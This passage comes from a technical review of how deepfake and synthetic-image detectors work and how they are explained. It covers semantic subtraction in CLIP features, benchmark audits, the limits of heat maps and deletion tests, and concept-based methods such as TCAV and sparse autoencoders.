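Subtracting the semantic component improved the scores on both unseen datasets at every strength tested, and Shuai and colleagues conclude that this component interferes with detection. But the largest gains are only 1.4 points on Celeb-DF v2 and 1.3 on DFDC. The gains also do not grow steadily with λ, since the score on Celeb-DF v2 rises, falls and rises again. On FaceForensics++, the score varies over a range of 1.1 points with no obvious pattern, which gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Every comparison also uses the same baseline, the probe at λ = 0, so if that probe scored slightly low by chance, every other strength would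 look better.

There is a deeper difficulty with the method. For any λ below 1, the subtraction does not remove identity but only scales it down, and a linear probe can scale it back up. A probe with weights *w* on the original features gives exactly the same scores as one with weights

*w* + [λ/(1 − λ)]*UU*ᵀ*w*

on the altered features. At λ = 0.8, this means making the weights five times as large along the identity directions. The probes trained for only two passes through the data, so they may not have got that far. The experiment thus shows what a briefly trained probe tends to learn when identity is fainter, and not how well it would do without identity.

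The test also removed content from frozen CLIP features, not from the fine-tuned detector whose errors Shuai and colleagues wanted to explain. A more direct test would subtract the identity component inside that detector and check whether it then correctly classifies the images it had gotten wrong. Subtracting random directions would serve as the baseline.

Shuai and colleagues recognise that content and evidence of forgery may overlap in the representation, so that removing one damages the other. They describe the trade-off with an approximate formula for the risk of error on a new dataset:

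risk ≈ *R*₀ + (1 − λ)²*A* + λ²*B*.

Here *R*₀ is the error that remains whatever λ is, *A* is the cost of keeping misleading content, and *B* is the cost of removing useful evidence along with it, either because the two are mixed or because the estimated directions are wrong. Setting the slope to zero gives the best strength,

λ* = *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If misleading content is weighted twice as heavily as lost evidence, for example, the best strength is two thirds. The shape of this curve is assumed rather than derived from a detector's behaviour. The curve has one lowest point, with performance getting steadily worse on either side, but the scores on Celeb-DF v2 do not follow that pattern.

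Geometric Semantic Decoupling, a method built on this idea, performs much better than the simple subtraction. A frozen copy of CLIP runs alongside the detector during training. In each of the last four layers, the method finds the 64 directions along which the frozen copy's features vary most from patch to patch, and subtracts part of the detector's features along those directions. It subtracts more from images with higher occupancy. After training on FaceForensics++, the detector averaged an AUROC of 94.5% on five unseen datasets of face videos, compared with 88.0% for a plain CLIP detector.

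This gain is substantial, but it is less clear that removing semantic content caused it. Nobody labelled the 64 directions, and the strongest variation among patches could reflect lighting, blur or position as well as meaning. Effort, which preserves the dominant directions, also did better than plain CLIP on the same datasets, averaging 91.8%. Since removing and preserving these directions both help, some of the benefit probably comes from restricting what fine-tuning can change. Real faces also remained fairly well grouped by identity after the subtraction, so the method did not remove identity completely.

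### A photographic look

Identity matters less for wholly generated images, which can show anything. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) studied what a linear detector on frozen CLIP responds to in such images. Of their three datasets, CNNSpot contains mostly GAN images. The other two, SynthBuster+ and their own SynthCLIC, pair each real photograph with images that newer generators made to match its content, which leaves little difference in subject matter for a detector to exploit. In SynthCLIC, the generators worked from a written description of the photograph.

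CLIP represents text and images in a shared space, which makes it possible to look for named properties without labelling any images. Willi and colleagues collected 168 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". If *t*⁺ and *t*⁻ are CLIP's vectors for the two descriptions, each scaled to length one, the direction for the property is

*v* = (*t*⁺ − *t*⁻) ÷ ‖*t*⁺ − *t*⁻‖,

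and an image's score for the property is the dot product of its own vector with *v*. The researchers generated the descriptions with ChatGPT, asking for photographic and perceptual properties and discouraging names of objects. The list can therefore reveal that a detector responds to a certain look, but it would hardly reveal a response to dogs or kitchens.

They then correlated each property with the detector's fake score, separately for real and generated images, so that a general difference between the two groups could not create a correlation. On SynthCLIC, images with higher fake scores tended to have clean framing (a correlation of 0.33), clean rendering in low light (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Images with lower fake scores tended to have the texture of instant film (0.30), a documentary look (0.22) and legible text (0.20). None of these correlations is strong, and even clean framing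 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the scores.

Comparing the pairs gives a similar result. Generated images usually had cleaner framing and low-light rendering than the photographs they were based on, and looked less like instant film or documentary photography. The largest shift was towards "streaked-background panning", the effect of following a moving subject with the camera. The generators probably did not imitate moving cameras that often, so this direction may represent something simpler, such as a smooth background.

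The named properties hold much of the information needed for detection. On SynthCLIC, the detector reached an AUROC of 92.1% using all 1,024 numbers from CLIP's last layer. A classifier limited to the space that images share with text reached 89.3%, and one limited to the 168 property scores reached 83.4%. Willi and colleagues stress that this measures what the properties can predict, not what the detector uses. They also built classifiers on text descriptions, taken either from their own list or from TextSpan, a set of 3,498 descriptions from earlier research on CLIP. Neither list was consistently better, and the highest-ranked descriptions changed when training started from different random numbers.

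Most of these properties are neither traces nor semantic content in the usual sense. A sharp photograph and a blurry one can show the same dog, but anyone can see the difference, and sharpness is not particular to one generator. Instant-film texture is closer to a camera trace. Framing concerns the arrangement of what is shown, and legible text is content. A detector that responds to this mixture uses more than faint regularities in the pixels, but it need not use much information about the subject of the picture.

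The tests across datasets give firmer evidence that the detector uses something other than generator traces. The table gives mean average precision, which is average precision calculated for each generator and then averaged across generators.

| Training set | Tested on SynthCLIC | Tested on SynthBuster+ | Tested on CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 92% | 79% | 42% |
| SynthBuster+ | 61% | 100% | 67% |
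| CNNSpot | 52% | 50% | 96% |
| All three | 87% | 98% | 88% |

In a further analysis, the detector trained on SynthCLIC had an AUROC of 9.4% on CNNSpot, which means it nearly always gave a GAN image a lower fake score than a real photograph. A detector that relied only on a trace that GANs do not leave should have scored about 50%. This detector must therefore have responded to something that is more common among the fakes in SynthCLIC but more common among the real images in CNNSpot. Photographic polish is a good candidate, because new generators make images that are cleaner than ordinary photographs, while many old GAN images have visible flaws. Differences in resolution or compression between the two datasets could produce a similar reversal. Retouching real photographs to look more polished, while controlling for the traces that retouching leaves, would help to tell these explanations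 apart.

A detector trained on CNNSpot learned something different. The two detectors' correlations with the 168 properties were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.008), and processing and artifacts mattered more on CNNSpot. So the two detectors had not found the same "synthetic look" in CLIP's representation. Willi and colleagues' results also qualify the early optimism about frozen encoders. Ojha and colleagues reported large gains on unseen diffusion models after training on ProGAN images, but the CLIP detector that Willi and colleagues trained on ProGAN images performed at about chance on newer generators. Willi and colleagues used only 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images, although earlier work suggests that CLIP detectors need few examples.

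### Human and generated paintings

CLIP's representation can separate human from generated images even without a trained detector. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) compared 1,474 generated paintings in the style of Western art from the Renaissance onwards with paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. Asperti used principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The human and generated paintings formed largely separate groups when plotted along the two leading directions.

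The groups stayed mostly apart when the paintings were in greyscale, and also when they were reduced to 112 by 112 pixels. They became thoroughly mixed only at 24 by 24 pixels. Very fine traces therefore cannot explain the separation. In a related test, a classifier received random square crops of the paintings. It was 51.6% accurate, about chance, when the crops were one tenth as wide as the painting's shorter side. Accuracy rose to 76.3% at one fifth and 94.3% at two fifths. Asperti concludes that the difference lies in patterns larger than fine texture but smaller than the whole composition.

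Another of Asperti's controls, converting every image to PNG, is weaker evidence against compression as a cause than Asperti took it to be. CLIP's vectors did not change after the conversion, but PNG stores pixels exactly, so it would keep all the marks of any earlier JPEG compression. The reduction to 112 pixels is better evidence because it destroys most fine compression marks.

To identify the intermediate patterns, Asperti tried to predict each painting's position along the two leading directions from interpretable statistics. Brightness, colour and simple contrast explained little. A scattering transform, which did better, applies filters of several sizes and orientations to the image, records the strength of each response, and then filters the responses again. Its outputs describe how patterns at different scales vary together. A linear model using these outputs explained 41% of the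 variation along one direction and 49% along the other, and a small neural network explained about 60% of both. Generated paintings produced stronger responses at every scale.

These results favour image statistics over depicted content as the explanation, but they do not rule out content. A greyscale painting reduced to 112 pixels still shows a recognisable ship or saint, and a crop two fifths as wide may too. The collections were also not paired by subject, so differences in what the paintings show could contribute to the separation. Statistics averaged over the whole image contain little direct information about the subject, but they can correlate with it, since a stormy sea and a formal portrait have different textures.

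Asperti also altered generated paintings to move them along the leading direction, changing each pixel by less than 5% of its possible range. The altered paintings looked almost the same to people, yet some moved far towards the human group. CLIP's vector can evidently change a lot when the depicted content does not. This is weaker evidence about what normally separates the groups, because neural networks are generally sensitive to small changes optimised in this way. Whether photographs separate for the same reasons is still unknown.

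### What benchmarks reward

If general-purpose encoders already separate real from fake, a high benchmark score may be weak evidence of what a specialised detector has learned. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* tested this with three frozen encoders pretrained on unlabelled videos, images or speech, none of which had been trained to detect fakes. It fitted linear probes to every layer and compared the best of them with published results for specialised detectors.

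| Medium and measure | Frozen encoder | Best linear probe | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated video, AUROC | V-JEPA 2 | 88.5% | 89.8% |
| Altered faces, AUROC | DINOv3 | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Synthetic speech, equal error rate | XLS-R | 4.78% | 4.04% |

Lower scores are better for speech. The probes came close to the best specialised detectors in all three media, and the video probe outperformed eight of the ten specialised detectors listed. Choosing the best layer after seeing its score makes the probes look slightly better than they are. Results also differed greatly between generators, which the averages don't show. For video, the AUROC was 100% on the generator used in training, but only 63% on Wan and 66% on Pika.

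The audit argues that if such a probe does well on a benchmark, the benchmark largely measures general understanding of images, video or speech, not forensic understanding. It is hard to establish that general understanding explains the score, because a general-purpose encoder may also represent forgery traces. Learning from unlabelled images does not require a network to discard noise, blur or a seam. For faces, the best probe used layer 6, while a similar probe on layer 11 scored 48.3%, no better than chance. Early layers tend to represent simple patterns such as edges and textures, so the successful face probe probably used low-level evidence. For video, the best probe used layer 22 and those on layer 1 scored no more than about 65%, so more abstract features may matter there.

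A similar score also doesn't mean that a specialised detector relies on the same information as the probe. In the seam experiments, BlenD and FS-VFM had similar averages but made different mistakes. The audit's more modest recommendation is sound. It is to test a frozen encoder with a linear probe on any new benchmark, and to look for evidence of forensic skill where the probe fails.

Some researchers argue that high-level semantics provide the most robust evidence of forgery and that detectors built on semantic encoders are harder to fool. This can be true even if semantic fallback occurs, since a detector may resist deliberate interference and still perform poorly on a new dataset. Willi and colleagues summarise earlier work in which CLIP-based detectors kept working after compression and resizing that made conventional detectors fail, and also when real photographs had passed through an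 autoencoder, which leaves a generator-like trace. But in the same summary, they write that CLIP is not inherently more robust to deliberate attack.

The autoencoder result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Nebioglu and colleagues that current detectors usually flag autoencoded photographs as fake. Their tests included C2P-CLIP, which is not a plain frozen encoder. Perhaps frozen CLIP features mainly capture patterns that survive resizing, while fine-tuned detectors learn to use finer traces. Testing the same encoder on the same photographs before and after fine-tuning would test this.

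## What heat maps show about a detector

Papers on forgery detection often use heat maps to support claims about what a detector relies on. A heat map is an overlay that marks the image regions responsible for a verdict. An accurate one shows where the detector's evidence is but does not identify that evidence, because heat-map methods display only the total of everything a region contributes.

### How a region gets its credit

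Grad-CAM is the most widely used explanation method for convolutional networks, according to *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026). It uses feature maps, the grids of activations that a network's filters produce as they move across an image. Each cell of a feature map corresponds to a region of the image. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) explains that Grad-CAM weights the feature maps from one of the last layers by the gradient of the predicted class's output, then combines them. The gradient measures how much a small change in an activation would change that output.

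Let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the activation of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and let *s* be the fake score. The weight of feature map *k* is its average gradient over all *Z* cells,

*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

and the heat map is

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

The sum over *k* hides which feature the detector found. Suppose one feature map responds to seams, another responds to misshapen teeth, and both have a weight of 0.5. A mouth with a seam activation of 4 and a teeth activation of 0 gets a heat of 2, and so does a mouth with a seam activation of 0 and a teeth activation of 4.

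Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If a neuron has relevance *R* and receives inputs *x*ᵢ with weights *w*ᵢ, a common version of the rule gives input *i* the share

*R*ᵢ = *R* (*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)₊ ÷ Σₖ (*w*ₖ*x*ₖ)₊,

where₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the neuron's relevance is 6 and its inputs contribute 2, 1 and −3, they receive 4, 2 and 0. LRP gives a finer map than Grad-CAM, but each pixel still ends up with a total over every path that leads to it, whether those paths run through filters for edges or filters for lips.

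A highlighted mouth is equally consistent with an odd expression, a seam or a compression mismatch. The descriptions in *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) go beyond what its heat maps show. The paper first links the highlighted mouth and eyes of a fake face to blending inconsistencies, then describes a more detailed view as concentrating on "unnatural mouth movements". The map cannot distinguish blending inconsistencies, which are traces of forgery, from unnatural movements, which are semantic content.

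### A detector whose heat maps looked random

In *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) studied a publicly released ResNet-50 detector that other researchers had trained only on ProGAN fakes. They wanted to know which features let it also catch images from six other GANs. They applied LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer map of individual pixels, to fakes it had scored at 95% or higher. The heat maps looked random, but on the same images the same methods gave meaningful maps for an object-recognition network, marking the eyes and whiskers of cats and the wheels and bodies of cars.

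The methods can produce readable maps of these images, so the scatter probably reflects something about the detector. Chandrasegaran and colleagues suggest that the detector learned features people cannot easily interpret. A trace that covers the whole image, such as an upsampling checkerboard, would also produce scattered maps, because there is no particular place to highlight. However, the comparison relies on judging example images by eye.

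The researchers then looked inside the network, which has about 27,000 feature maps. They ranked each one by its share of the relevance in its layer,

*ω*ₖ = average of [Σ max(0, *r*ₖ(*i*, *j*)) ÷ Σ |*r*|],

where *r*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the LRP relevance of feature map *k* in one cell, the lower sum covers every feature map in the layer, and the average is over 1,000 ProGAN fakes. They switched off the top 114 by setting their activations to zero, and repeated the test with 114 random feature maps. The table gives the percentage of fakes the detector classified correctly.

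| Generator | Nothing switched off | Top 114 off | Random 114 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 3.2% | 96.1% |
| StyleGAN2 | 95.0% | 11.3% | 96.9% |
| BigGAN | 85.1% | 18.3% | 85.0% |
| CycleGAN | 92.6% | 17.4% | 96.2% |
| StarGAN | 89.3% | 35.9% | 91.7% |

With the top 114 feature maps turned off, the detector still classified 99.4% of the real photographs in the ProGAN test correctly, so it was labelling almost everything real. This is partly because the researchers chose the maps using a ranking that favours those that push the score towards "fake", so removing them should lower the scores of fakes more than removing random maps would.

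Average precision is more informative, because it would not change if every score fell by the same amount. It dropped from 100% to 69.8% for ProGAN and from 99.1% to 55.3% for StyleGAN2, which is close to guessing. The detector evidently uses these few feature maps to tell real from fake, even for generators that were not used to rank them. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map gives, but it does not show what the feature maps respond to.

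### Colour as content or trace

Chandrasegaran and colleagues located the most relevant cell in each top feature map and traced its relevance back to a patch of pixels. For many feature maps, the patches shared a colour across images from all seven GANs. For others, the patches showed rapid changes in brightness, which the researchers describe as frequency or texture artifacts.

Converting the fakes to greyscale lowered the median fake probability by more than 89% for every GAN the detector had not trained on. The peak activation changed significantly in 85.1% of the top feature maps on ProGAN images, and in 68.4% to 86.8% on images from the other GANs. In a second detector, built on EfficientNet, the share was 37.0% to 51.9%. Running the same test on low-ranked feature maps would show whether sensitivity to colour is specific to the top ones.

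The results for the ResNet-50 detector are less dramatic when measured by average precision.

| Generator | Average precision, colour | Average precision, greyscale | Fakes caught, colour | Fakes caught, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 81.5% |
| StyleGAN | 99.3% | 96.7% | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| GauGAN | 98.8% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 78.8% |
| BigGAN | 90.4% | 75.2% | 85.1% | 48.8% |
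| CycleGAN | 97.9% | 84.2% | 92.6% | 41.0% |

Removing colour mostly shifted the scores of StyleGAN and GauGAN fakes towards "real", but the scores still separated these fakes from the photographs nearly as well as before. The scores separated BigGAN and CycleGAN fakes from the photographs much less well once colour was removed.

Greyscale pictures are also unlike most training images, which could by itself lower the scores. As a control, the researchers gave greyscale pictures to an object classifier with the same architecture as their EfficientNet detector. Its median probability for the correct class fell by only 17%. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although recognising an object from its shape may be easier without colour than detecting a forgery.

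Another experiment suggests that detectors can work without colour. The researchers trained a new ResNet-50 detector with half the images converted to greyscale. On greyscale fakes, its average precision was 87.6% for BigGAN and 91.1% for CycleGAN, and on colour images it did nearly as well as the original detector. Its top feature maps largely responded to patterns, including wheels and zebra stripes. Judging by the highlighted patches, these maps could encode objects or respond to fine, regular detail that generators reproduce poorly.

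As with a green cast on skin or leaves, colour counts as content only if the detector relates it to what the picture shows. Chandrasegaran and colleagues hypothesise that GANs fail to reproduce the rarer colours found in real photographs, which would be a trace. Converting an image to greyscale cannot show whether the detector uses content or a trace, because it removes both kinds of evidence. The same feature maps picked out the same colours in pictures of many different subjects, which makes it more likely that the detector uses a trace. A researcher could test this more directly by swapping the colours of a yellow banana and a blue cup in the same picture. The overall palette would stay about the same, so a detector that responds only to the palette should barely change its score, provided that both versions have gone through the same software.

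### Broad heat maps and generalisation

Heat maps may still tell us about a detector's overall behaviour. In *Cross-Dataset Deepfake Detection*, Brodarič, Štruc and Peer (2024) trained each detector on fakes from one of seven face-forging programs, tested it on all seven, and inspected Grad-CAM maps of its last convolutional layer. They concluded that detectors generalise better when their heat maps cover a larger area of the face, perhaps because they capture different artifacts in different places.

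The evidence comes mainly from HF-FFD, a detector that adds filters for high-frequency noise to Xception. Brodarič and colleagues saw large active areas in its heat maps after training on NeuralTextures, FaceSwap and FaceShifter, and a small one after training on the diffusion program DiffFace. Averaging their results over the six programs absent from training gives an AUROC of 89.2% for NeuralTextures, 87.2% for FaceSwap, 76.2% for FaceShifter and 51.9% for DiffFace. This fits the conclusion that detectors with larger active areas are better at detecting forgeries from unfamiliar programs. But training on Face2Face, which they did not place in the large-area group, gave an average of 77.4%, slightly higher than FaceShifter's.

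The areas were judged by eye, so the study doesn't show how strong the relationship is. A detector could also produce a broad map without using content, if one trace covers the whole face or the forging program alters more of it.

### Measuring the quality of a heat map

Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, replaced visual impressions with measurements. Three of their metrics describe how easy a map is to read:

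- smoothness, based on how much neighbouring pixels differ
- locality, based on how far the heat spreads in space and time
- sparsity, based on how much of the heat lies in a few pixels

A map can do well on all three and still misrepresent the detector, while an accurate map of a trace that covers the whole frame would do badly.

Their other main test uses videos in which the location of the fake part is known. They copied only the eyes, nose or mouth from a fake video into its real counterpart, then measured how much of the heat fell inside the edited region. On videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the share was 17.4% for a convolutional detector and 22.1% for a transformer, which also detected fakes more accurately. Eyes and mouths are small, so a map with evenly spread heat would also score low. Its score would equal the edited region's share of the picture, which would be a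 useful baseline.

Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a detector might compare one part of the face with another, such as a smiling mouth with frowning eyes, but they treat only the edited region as the correct explanation because users want to see the manipulation. If only the mouth had been edited, a detector that picked up the mismatch would score lower for any heat on the eyes, even though the eyes are part of the evidence that a detector of semantic inconsistency should use.

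They also asked 34 people to rate four ways of displaying the heat. The raters preferred the version that added up the heat within each facial part and highlighted the whole part. This version will always make the detector look as if it reasons about eyes and mouths, because separate face-parsing software drew the outlines.

### Sanity checks

A heat map can look convincing even if it depends little on the detector. The features that stand out in a portrait, such as the eyes and mouth, have strong edges, so a method that partly copies edges from the image will highlight them for almost any network.

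To test whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones. They randomize the whole network at once, successive layers, or one layer at a time, and compare the new maps with the originals. If the map hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. For example, the function *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ has the gradient (*w*₁, *w*₂), so an explanation based on the gradient has to change when the weights do. In a related check, they train the network on shuffled labels.

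*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found Guided Grad-CAM, among other methods, to be independent of the weights. This casts some doubt on the random-looking maps, half of which came from that method. However, Guided Grad-CAM produced visibly different maps for the forgery detector and the object classifier on the same images, so they must have depended on the network to some extent.

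The outcome of the check also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. There, even guided backpropagation, the pixel-level component of Guided Grad-CAM, passed the check. Cropped faces lack this contrast because they all have the same layout. A useful check for a face-forgery detector would compare its maps with those of the same network before it was trained on forgeries. Passing would show that the maps depend on that training, but not that they mark the right places.

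### Deletion tests on forgery detectors

Deleting the highlighted regions tests a map more directly. If a map ranks the regions of an image *x* by importance, and *x*ₖ is the image with the top *k* regions removed, the area over the perturbation curve is

AOPC = average over *k* of [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*ₖ)].

A map that has found what matters should produce a larger drop than a random ranking.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to a detector that uses a frozen vision transformer to identify generated product photographs. The study compared 17 maps with a random one on 200 photographs with local AI edits and 60 wholly generated images. Two of the 17 were controls that ignored the detector and marked either the centre of the image or its edges. The table gives some of the results. Overlap measures how well a map picks out the edited pixels,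 with 1 being perfect.

| Map | AOPC advantage, edited | AOPC advantage, generated | Overlap with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (blurs one region at a time) | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Combined region map | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 |
| Centre of the image | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

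Twelve maps clearly beat the random map on edited photographs and eight did on generated images, but no version of Grad-CAM did on either. How much a map overlapped the edits was a poor guide to its faithfulness. Edits tend to be central, so a blob in the centre of the picture matched them about as well as the best map did. Occlusion overlapped them much less but did best on the deletion test among the maps shown.

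The ranking also depended on the detector and on how regions were deleted. On an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat the random one. On that version, filling the deleted regions with average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the advantage for region-based maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns of the same sensitivity to what replaces the deleted areas and to their size. Forgery detectors may be especially vulnerable because a blurred square leaves a new seam.

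Grad-CAM did better in Biswas's *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), which tested detectors trained on face swaps. Biswas divided each image into 64 squares, removed them one at a time, and measured the rank correlation between the heat in each square and the drop in fake probability when it was removed. He used ranks because probabilities near 1 change little even when the detector's raw score changes a lot. A two-point fall in the raw score lowers the probability by only 0.002 if the score starts at 8, but by 0.46 if it starts at 1. Ranking the squares by the size of the drop gives the same order on either scale.

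Across 20 generators, this measure of faithfulness rose with the detector's AUROC (correlation 0.94). On images from the face-swapping program SimSwap, where the AUROC was 94.8%, hotter squares tended to matter more. On images from the image generator PixArt, where it was 43.3%, a square's heat was unrelated to how much it mattered. The correlation describes how faithfulness varies with performance, not how faithful the maps are. Still, the results suggest that Grad-CAM can find the regions a convolutional detector uses, at least on forgeries the detector detects well. Kuturin and colleagues studied a different architecture and different images, which may explain why they found no such benefit.

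### Which claims a heat map can test

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the detector's verdict, so it reveals little about what the detector encodes. If a detector encodes the presence of glasses but doesn't use it to reach the verdict, the map should leave the glasses unmarked. Even if the map marks them, the detector may be responding to a forgery trace on the frames rather than to the presence of glasses.

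The claim that a detector uses content is easier to test with heat maps. A map that passes deletion tests shows that the verdict depends on something in the highlighted region, which may be a trace or content. If removing the mouth in several ways never changes the verdict, the detector probably doesn't need the mouth to classify those images, though it may use the mouth when other evidence is missing.

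Heat maps are least suited to showing that a detector recognises semantic inconsistency, because such inconsistency lies in the relation between things. Suppose a detector gives a portrait a fake score of 0.6 if the earrings differ and 0.2 if they match. If one earring is a hoop and the other a stud, changing either to match the other lowers the score by 0.4, so an accurate map marks both. Swapping the earrings leaves them mismatched, and the score stays at 0.6. A heat map gives each earring a separate value, so it cannot distinguish this detector from one that treats each earring as suspicious by itself.

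## Explaining a detector through named concepts

A heat map adds up everything a region contributes to a verdict. Concept-based explanations are meant to split that total into named parts, so that an analyst sees "blurred edge" or "misshapen teeth" instead of a bright patch over a mouth. Any such explanation depends on two claims: that some unit or direction inside the detector affects the verdict, and that the name describes what that unit or direction responds to. Published work on forgery detectors supports the first claim fairly well and the second much less.

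### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named the units of a network by comparing where each unit is active with where known things appear. They assembled pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They ran the pictures through a network and kept only the strongest 0.5% of each unit's activations. If *M* is the set of pixels where a unit is active and *L* the set labelled with a concept, their overlap is

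IoU = |*M* ∩ *L*| ÷ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

with both counts summed over all the pictures. For example, if a unit is active on 60 pixels, a mouth covers 100, and 40 pixels belong to both, the union has 120 pixels and the overlap is 0.33. Each unit gets the name of the concept it overlaps most, provided the overlap exceeds 0.04.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of a layer in one network. The rotated layer supports exactly the same classifications, but together its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. So some directions in a representation are much easier to name than others, and searching through many labels does not by itself explain why a name fits.

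A name can fit a unit and still be wrong. Among the units that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names at the highest layer tested and 37% at the lowest. The method named one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". In forensics, such an error could make a trace look like content. The method also has to choose from the labels it was given. If nobody has labelled blending seams, a unit that responds to seams around mouths will probably be named "mouth".

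### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, began with the concept instead of the unit. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, and trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The vector *v* at right angles to the probe's boundary, scaled to length one, is the concept direction. If *f*(*x*) stands for the activations of picture *x*, and *h* for the "zebra" output that the later layers compute from them, the sensitivity of that output to stripes is

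*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

*S*(*x*) is the rate at which the output rises as the activations move slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one.

Any two sets of pictures will produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out meaningless directions, but a direction that passes may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. When they used a "CEO" direction to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, which suggests the direction reflected business clothing.

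*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes concept directions that mix related concepts, have no consistent counterpart in other layers, or depend on where in the picture the concept appears. This last problem is a particular risk with cropped faces. The mouth is in nearly the same place in every crop, so a "mouth" direction could represent the lower middle of the frame instead.

TCAV is useful for forensics because the researcher can define a trace as the concept. She could make two copies of a set of genuine faces, add a seam around the mouth in one copy, and save both in the same way. Since the faces would match, the resulting direction should mainly represent the seam.

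### Learning directions without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder searches for candidates by learning to copy a network's activations through a layer in which few units are active at once. For an activation vector *x*, a common version computes

*h* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and *x̂* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂,

and training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*h*ⱼ|,

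as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The first term keeps the copy accurate, and the second pushes most of the numbers in *h* to zero. The hidden layer usually has many more units than the original, in what *LatentDiff* (2026) calls an overcomplete dictionary. With so many units available, each can specialise in one feature.

The units come without names, so researchers often guess what a unit represents from the pictures that activate it most. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work on vision models by Stevens and colleagues, who argue that an interpretation also requires controlled interventions.

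Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, take a different approach and learn two directions for each concept. The encoding direction *s* is the way a representation moves when more of the concept is present. The decoding direction *w* is the one that measures how much is there. The two differ whenever something unrelated also varies. Suppose a patch of the picture has the representation

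*x* = α*s* + β*d*,

where α is the amount of the concept and β the amount of something else. To recover α, *w* must satisfy *w*·*s* = 1 and *w*·*d* = 0. If *s* = (1, 0) and *d* = (1, 1), then *w* = (1, −1). A patch with α = 2 and β = 3 has *x* = (5, 3), and *w*·*x* gives 2, as it should. But a researcher who tried to add the concept by moving *x* along *w* would also reduce β, so experiments that change a concept should use *s*.

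The method finds these pairs by balancing several objectives. One favours assigning each patch to only a few concepts, and another keeps each decoding direction at right angles to the encoding directions of the other concepts. A third guides the search towards directions that affect the network's prediction. For this, the method moves every patch to a point on the decision boundary of every concept detector, and favours directions for which the network's prediction then becomes as uncertain as possible. In a test on artificial data with three known concepts, the method recovered all three, but the data followed the linear formula that the method assumes.

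### Sixteen directions in a face detector

Vanian and colleagues applied this method to the twelfth block of their Xception detector. They tried between 12 and 24 directions and settled on 16, weighing how simple the concepts looked against how well the interventions described below worked. Concept *i* counts as present in a patch *x* when

*w*ᵢᵀ*x* − *b*ᵢ > 0,

where *b*ᵢ is a learned threshold.

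They named the directions from facial regions and example images, and measured each one's effect on the verdict with a test called RCAV. The test shifts representations along the encoding direction and records how consistently the probability of a class rises or falls. A score of 1 means the probability always rises, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no consistent effect. The table lists half of the directions. Each score is for the class in the direction's name, and the last five columns give the percentage of test images in which the direction is active.

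| Name | Best-matching region (overlap) | Effect | Genuine | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-nose | Nose (0.19) | 0.94 | 91.8 | 5.4 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 83.5 |
| real-eyes | Right eyebrow (0.07) | 0.84 | 84.3 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 80.2 |
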